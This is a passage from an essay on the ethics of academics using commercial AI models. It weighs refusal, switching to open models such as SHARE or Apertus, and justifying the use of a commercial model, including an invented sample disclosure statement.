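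Even here, the argument doesn't show that a researcher should switch to another developer. She usually can't find out whose ratings trained a particular model. If Hedfeld is right about competition, a rival developer will face the same pressure to save money and keep its suppliers secret. She would have a much clearer duty to switch if one developer could show that its raters were fairly paid and its model worked equally well for her research.

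After the settlement over Anthropic's pirated books, the remaining objection is to training without consent. If such training is wrong, the argument against research with the company's products is nearly as strong as it is for data work, because the practice continues, most authors receive nothing, and present customers fund it. Someone who agrees with Alsup's comparison between a model and a human reader will reject the premise that such training is wrong.

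Publishers, not developers, decided to sell scholars' work without asking them, so the argument applies more to writing a book for Routledge than to using Microsoft's Copilot.

The argument is also weak when applied to retired models and university contracts. A developer that withdraws a model on proper notice may waste a team's work, and a cheap contract may make a university dependent, but neither is the kind of serious wrong that makes everyone who uses the product complicit.

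The complicity argument is weakest for the ChatGPT logs and the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI opposed the court orders over the logs, so its customers can hardly be complicit in them, and nobody has shown that the company used Buckmaster's drafts. Researchers still have good reasons to keep confidential interviews and unpublished proofs away from OpenAI, but those reasons would hold even if the company had never wronged anyone.

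## What researchers do: refuse, switch models, or use and justify

A researcher who thinks a developer has done wrong can refuse to use generative AI, switch to a model that raises fewer objections, or use the commercial model and explain why. Each option has advocates, but surveys suggest that many researchers with doubts keep working much as before, with a few precautions.

### What researchers report doing

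In *I'm categorizing LLM as a productivity tool*, Kapania, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) who had used language models, and interviewed 16 in October and November 2023. Of the 50 surveyed, 30 had noticed ethical problems in their latest project, ten had not, and ten were unsure. Respondents most often mentioned data privacy (19 people), authorship (16), harmful output (14), copyright (11) and consent (10). The answer choices described in the paper did not include data workers' pay, so the survey can't show how much respondents cared about it.

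In the interviews, concern seldom led to action. One researcher who worked on creative writing thought the topic too harmless to need precautions. Most saw no need to tell participants or ethics boards that they used a language model, and one compared the model to a grammar checker. Others used it for only a few tasks or discussed the problem with their team. One interviewee traced responsibility for a harmful output from the user to the researcher who built the system, then to the researcher's adviser, and finally to OpenAI. Several people can share the blame for a harm, but this reasoning lets each of them wait for someone else to act.

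The study covered only people who already used language models, and 13 of the 16 interviewees worked in the United States, so it can't show how many researchers refuse. The mixture of interest and unease is older than ChatGPT. *United in Big Data?* (Favaretto, De Clercq and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 39 Swiss and American academics in 2018 and 2019. Most wanted to use data that companies had collected, though they worried about the companies' lack of transparency.

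For *LLMs as Research Tools*, Liao, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 816 published authors, 81 percent of whom had used language models in their research. About 55 percent of those who answered the question about developers said that their view of a model's risks and benefits would depend on whether a company or a nonprofit had made it. Of the 386 people who explained their answer, 59 percent preferred models from open-source or nonprofit developers, and only 3 percent preferred commercial ones. Those who preferred open-source or nonprofit models distrusted companies' incentives and secrecy, while those who preferred commercial models expected better quality and support.

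These figures may overstate the preference for nonprofits. Several of the survey's authors work at AI2, the nonprofit that makes the OLMo models, and they recruited through AI2's search engine for papers. The survey also asked what people preferred, not which developer's models they used. Liao and colleagues found that how often people used the models was much more closely related to how useful they found them than to their ethical concerns.

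### Refusing to use generative AI

A prominent call for refusal came from the Netherlands, where on 27 June 2025 the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij and 29 colleagues addressed an open letter, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, to the boards of Dutch universities. They asked the boards to keep AI out of university software, ban it from student assignments, stop repeating the industry's claims, protect staff who object and reconsider their universities' financial ties with AI companies. The proposed ban covers students' work, not research, so a biologist who signed could still use a language model to label images without contradicting the letter.

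Many of the same people then wrote a position paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (Guest, Suarez and colleagues). It compares universities' acceptance of AI companies' arguments with their earlier acceptance of arguments from the tobacco and petroleum industries. The comparison is most useful for research about AI itself. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, warns that industry money steers scientists towards questions that suit technology companies, much as tobacco money once did in medicine. The comparison applies much less well to the ecologist who had Claude sort 10,000 abstracts, because she studies beetles and Anthropic has no interest in what she finds.

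The third text is narrower. Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) wrote *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* on behalf of 419 researchers from 32 countries. In reflexive research, scholars interpret interviews or other texts and examine how their own background shapes the interpretation. The signatories argue that a language model can't make meaning, that people should do this kind of research, and that generative AI harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content, such as Sama's labellers in Nairobi. Glessmer (2026), who welcomed the letter, quotes its admission that the last point is more an ethical objection than a methodological one.

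All three texts mix complaints about companies with complaints about the technology. One way to separate the two kinds is to imagine a model that a public university trained on the work of willing authors, with well-paid raters. Most objections to companies' conduct would not apply to that model, but objections to the technology would.

| Text | Objections to companies' conduct | Objections to the technology |
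|---|---|---|
| Dutch open letter | Misleading marketing; taking scholars' work without credit; using universities' data for training; influence through funding | Text produced without regard for truth; loss of students' skills |
| Guest and colleagues | Marketing that discourages scrutiny; the industry's influence on universities | Threats to critical thinking and expertise |
| Jowsey and colleagues | Harm to the workers who filter toxic content | Inability to make meaning; the need for a human interpreter |

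Environmental harm would remain in part, because even the public university would need electricity and chips.

The published replies deal mostly with the technology. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, in Replication Index's *Against the “Against”*, complains that Guest and colleagues treat all AI use as uncritical. He recommends AI for learning statistics, testing arguments and making difficult texts easier to read. As a non-native speaker, he also uses it to polish his English, so that reviewers judge his ideas rather than his fluency. He wrote the reply with ChatGPT. His examples are good evidence that careful scholars can benefit from AI, but reading ChatGPT's answers carefully does not help the people who rated those answers.

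Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on online learning, thinks that no technology in his field has attracted more criticism than AI, so he finds it odd to call its adoption uncritical. He argues that critics should defend values such as openness and sustainability directly instead of attacking AI, which he thinks helps their opponents more than it helps those values. His advice suits the objections to companies' conduct, since a demand for fair pay would apply to every supplier, including one whose model the critics liked.

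Several other qualitative researchers have replied to Jowsey and colleagues. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, fear that rejecting generative AI entirely would isolate the field and stop qualitative methods from developing. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about bias and the environment but does not think they justify a complete ban. She wants researchers to distinguish AI-led analysis from analysis in which people keep authority over interpretation. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* points out that many models are open and run locally. This is a good answer to the worries about privacy and corporate control, but not to the claim that interpretation needs a human.

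Refusing is harder for some researchers than for others. The ecologist could pay Anthropic $35 to sort her abstracts. If she refused, she would need about two weeks to sort them herself, or about $1,600 to pay an assistant for 80 hours at $20 an hour. A scholar who writes in a second language might have to pay an editor for every article. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, women and non-binary researchers rated the use of language models as less acceptable than men did (3.24 against 3.60 on a five-point scale). If they also refused more often than men, more of the burden would fall on them. In *Revisiting generative AI in psycholinguistics*, a researcher who has never used generative AI in research or teaching accepts that not using it might even affect tenure.

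A researcher who refuses to use a developer's products stops paying it herself and keeps her participants' words and her unpublished ideas off its servers. Refusing does not compensate anyone for past wrongs, and her publisher may still sell her articles to that developer. Refusing completely is also hard when a university builds AI into its email and word processor. The Dutch signatories were therefore right to address university boards, who can change those systems and whose contracts are large enough for a developer to notice.

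### Switching to an open model

Researchers who want to use a language model but object to the company behind it can switch to another model. Spirling (2023), in *Why open-source generative AI models are an ethical way forward for science*, argued that governments should fund large collaborations like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to build open models for research. Later supporters of open models have mostly stressed reproducibility and control. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, advise psychologists to prefer open models and agree on what to report. Crockett objects to building social science on models that companies can alter to suit their own goals.

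Finding an alternative is no longer difficult. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, list 23 model families, 21 of which include at least one model with downloadable weights. They suggest that researchers start with a small open model and test it on their own task, and they count the ethics of the training data among the reasons to choose one model over another.

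An open-weight model can still come from a company with a bad record. Meta, for example, took books from shadow libraries to train Llama. A historian who downloads Llama pays Meta nothing, and Meta never sees her prompts. But if she objected to Claude because Anthropic used pirated books, she has the same reason to object to Llama. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) also warns that many developers who advertise open models release only the weights and keep the training data secret. One respondent told Liao and colleagues that such models are "essentially black boxes".

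Several groups have tried to build models with cleaner data:

| Model | Training text | Rule on permission | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, from the team behind the Common Pile | Public-domain and openly licensed text | Only text that anyone may reuse | Close to Meta's Llama 2 of the same size, from 2023 |
| Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions | Public web pages and other open collections | Leaves out sites that block AI crawlers | Close to similar open-weight models on multilingual tests at its release in 2025 |
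| SHARE, from Erasmus University Rotterdam and the Open University | Wikipedia, old books and open-access papers | Relies on the EU's exception for research | Slightly below Microsoft's Phi-4 on a test of social science and humanities text |

Comma has the strictest rule on permission, though a blogger who chose an open licence in 2010 probably wasn't thinking of AI. Apertus was trained on far more of the web. Its developers applied current robots.txt refusals to pages that crawlers had collected years earlier, so a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 could keep its 2018 articles out of the training data. But an author who had never heard of robots.txt could not use it to refuse. Both models are far behind the best commercial models of late 2026, although they may do well enough on simple tasks.

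*SHARE* (Gonçalves, de Jager and colleagues, 2026) shows what a university can do with a small budget. The team trained one model with about 4 billion weights, and by April 2026 they had completed 15 percent of the training of another with 14 billion. They tested the larger model on 275 new abstracts in which it had to choose between words such as "positive" and "negative". It chose correctly in about 212 cases and Phi-4 in about 225, although Phi-4's training text was about 100 times as large. After a correction for some words being more common than others, the gap shrank to about six abstracts. The result is encouraging, but the test is small and measures knowledge of these fields rather than the ability to follow instructions.

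Gonçalves and colleagues discussed their plans with publishers and authors, who complained that commercial developers exploited open-access work. The researchers therefore forbid commercial use of SHARE and the use of its output to train other models. They did not ask each author for permission because they considered this unfeasible at the scale they needed. Academic publishers say much the same about their sales to AI companies. The main difference is that nobody may charge for access to SHARE, which leaves little to complain about for authors who object to companies profiting from their work. The objection to training without consent still applies.

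SHARE also avoids the problem of underpaid raters, because its developers released it without the training stage in which people rank a model's answers. They found no suitable rankings for the social sciences and humanities, and their early attempts to teach the model to follow instructions made its writing worse. As a result, SHARE can't serve as a chat assistant. Its main interface, MIRROR, generates no text. It marks the words in a scholar's draft that the model rates as unlikely. A marked word may be a typing error or a new idea, and the scholar has to decide which. In one test, the larger model rated "locations" as an unlikely word to follow "African" and "American" as one of the most likely, which reveals a bias in the scholarship it was trained on.

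Even this project depended on large companies. Gonçalves and colleagues disclose that the chip maker Nvidia paid for part of the computing through an academic grant and that they used Claude and Gemini for coding. A researcher who insisted on a model made without commercial help would probably find none, so it is more useful to ask how much of a model's development raises the problem she objects to.

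Some developers teach fully open models to answer questions by training them on answers from commercial models, a method the makers of Vicuna used with ChatGPT conversations. The people who rated ChatGPT's answers then contribute indirectly to the new model, and their pay may be no easier to trace. Rules about training data protect authors, but they protect data workers only if the developer also publishes how it hired and paid them.

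Switching models takes some researchers little money but a good deal of time. According to *LLMs in Qualitative Research*, an 8-billion-weight model from the Qwen family needs about 8 gigabytes of memory just to load, and more to run. Many recent laptops can handle that, but larger models need equipment that a historian without a grant may not have. Researchers also have to install and test the model. A hosting company can run it for them, but then their prompts go to that company.

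An open-weight model on her university's computer remains the best choice for the sociologist with the farm worker's interview. A model like Comma would suit the historian who objects to pirated books, if it transcribed old letters well enough. Neither model would help much with a researcher's concern about the raters, if that is her main one.

### Using a commercial model and justifying the choice

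Many researchers will conclude that a commercial model is the best tool for a particular study. Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024), in *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, propose that these researchers should have to explain their choice. This would reverse the usual practice, in which a researcher who uses a little-known open model has to explain why she did not use ChatGPT.

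Reviewers can force authors to pay a company they would rather avoid. If a reviewer of a paper on a new open model demands a comparison with GPT-4, the author has to buy access from OpenAI or risk rejection. To prevent this, the computational linguist Anna Rogers proposed that nobody may require a comparison with a system that is not "open and reasonably reproducible", a rule Willison quotes in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*. ACL Rolling Review's advice to its reviewers follows the same principle.

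Which reasons justify using a product depends on the study. Michaelov and colleagues accept a closed model when the researcher is studying how people use a popular product, looking for harms the model could already be causing, or needs a rough upper limit against which to compare open models. A psychologist investigating how teenagers talk to ChatGPT therefore has a justification, because she could not answer her question with another model. "My department already has a licence" is a weak reason on its own, although it may be a fair one for a doctoral student with no money.

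Researchers who justify using a commercial model still have to limit the harm. *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* (2024) advises those who can't use an open model to anonymise their data and avoid services that train on what users submit. It also recommends deciding in advance which tasks to give the model and describing these uses on consent forms.

### What journals, funders and conferences require

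Most official rules cover whether and how authors use AI, not which company's AI they use. By 2023 the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, required authors to disclose generative AI use fully, and the Association for Computational Linguistics wanted them to explain the extent and nature of their use. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors to disclose how they used AI and does not allow them to list a chatbot as an author. The US National Institutes of Health bars its grant reviewers from using generative AI, mainly to keep applications confidential.

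The European Commission comes closest to asking researchers to examine a tool's supplier in its guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in March 2024. It tells researchers to check who manages a tool, where it runs and what may happen to the information they enter, and it encourages universities to run or govern their own tools where possible. These recommendations are not binding, and they concern privacy and intellectual property. The Commission also says that responsible use should take account of AI's effects on society and the environment, but it does not ask researchers to find out how a developer pays its data workers or obtains the books it trains on.

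NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors who hire online workers to pay them at least the local minimum wage. The rule covers a computer scientist who pays 30 people to rate 1,000 answers. If she instead buys access to a model whose developer hired thousands of raters, she doesn't have to say anything about their pay. She controls only the wages in her own study, which is a good reason not to hold her responsible for the developer's wages, but not a reason to leave them unmentioned.

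Conflict-of-interest rules also cover researchers' ties to suppliers. If OpenAI gives a laboratory free credits to evaluate ChatGPT, most journals would expect the authors to declare the credits as they would a grant. Crockett wants researchers to be more open about such funding and to do more work that doesn't depend on it. Researchers who pay full price like any other customer have nothing to declare.

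### A model statement

The ecologist could put the following in her methods section. The study and its figures are invented.

> We used Claude Fable 5.1, through Anthropic's API, to sort 10,000 published abstracts by topic on 12 October 2026. Two of us had first labelled 500 of them by hand, and Claude's labels matched ours on 94 percent of those. A fully open model that we ran ourselves matched ours on 81 percent, and its mistakes would have changed our main result. Anthropic says it uses data work platforms that share its belief in fair pay, but it does not publish the rates. It has also trained models on books without asking their authors. We could not find out who rated the answers used to train this model. We sent Anthropic no personal or unpublished material, paid it $35 and received nothing from it. Our prompts, labels and hand-checked sample are public.

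The comparison lets readers see that the open model would have mislabelled about 1,300 more abstracts and judge whether this was reason enough to use Claude, rather than take the ecologist's word that she needed it. If the open model had agreed with her on 93 percent of abstracts, the statement would have been hard to defend, and she should have switched. She could find out what Anthropic discloses from its system card and the summary of training data that EU law requires.

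Writing the statement would take her an hour or so, and labelling 500 abstracts by hand would take perhaps a day, though she needs a checked sample either way. She may also lose some readers' respect by disclosing. One respondent to Liao and colleagues' survey thought that "academic shame" kept some researchers from admitting that they used language models, and some of Kapania and colleagues' interviewees feared that disclosure would cast doubt on their results. Biologists and medical researchers felt less comfortable than computer scientists telling reviewers about their use. If journals required the same statement from everyone, honest authors would have less to lose by making it.

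The statement deals with the risks to her results, because readers can check the labels even after Anthropic retires the model. It also shows that she put nobody's private information at risk. But mentioning the raters does not raise their pay, and writers still receive nothing for the use of their books in training. She could do more by giving money to an organisation that supports data workers, or by asking her university to raise the question of pay when it next buys access.

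Such statements could also become routine. If every author copies the same two sentences about Anthropic's secrecy, editors and readers will stop noticing them. Editors could reduce this risk by asking for the result of the comparison with an open model, which will differ from study to study, and by returning papers that give no reason for using a commercial model.

Editors could also ask authors what the developer discloses about its data workers' pay. At present most would have to answer "almost nothing." A developer that published its rates would let its customers give a better answer.
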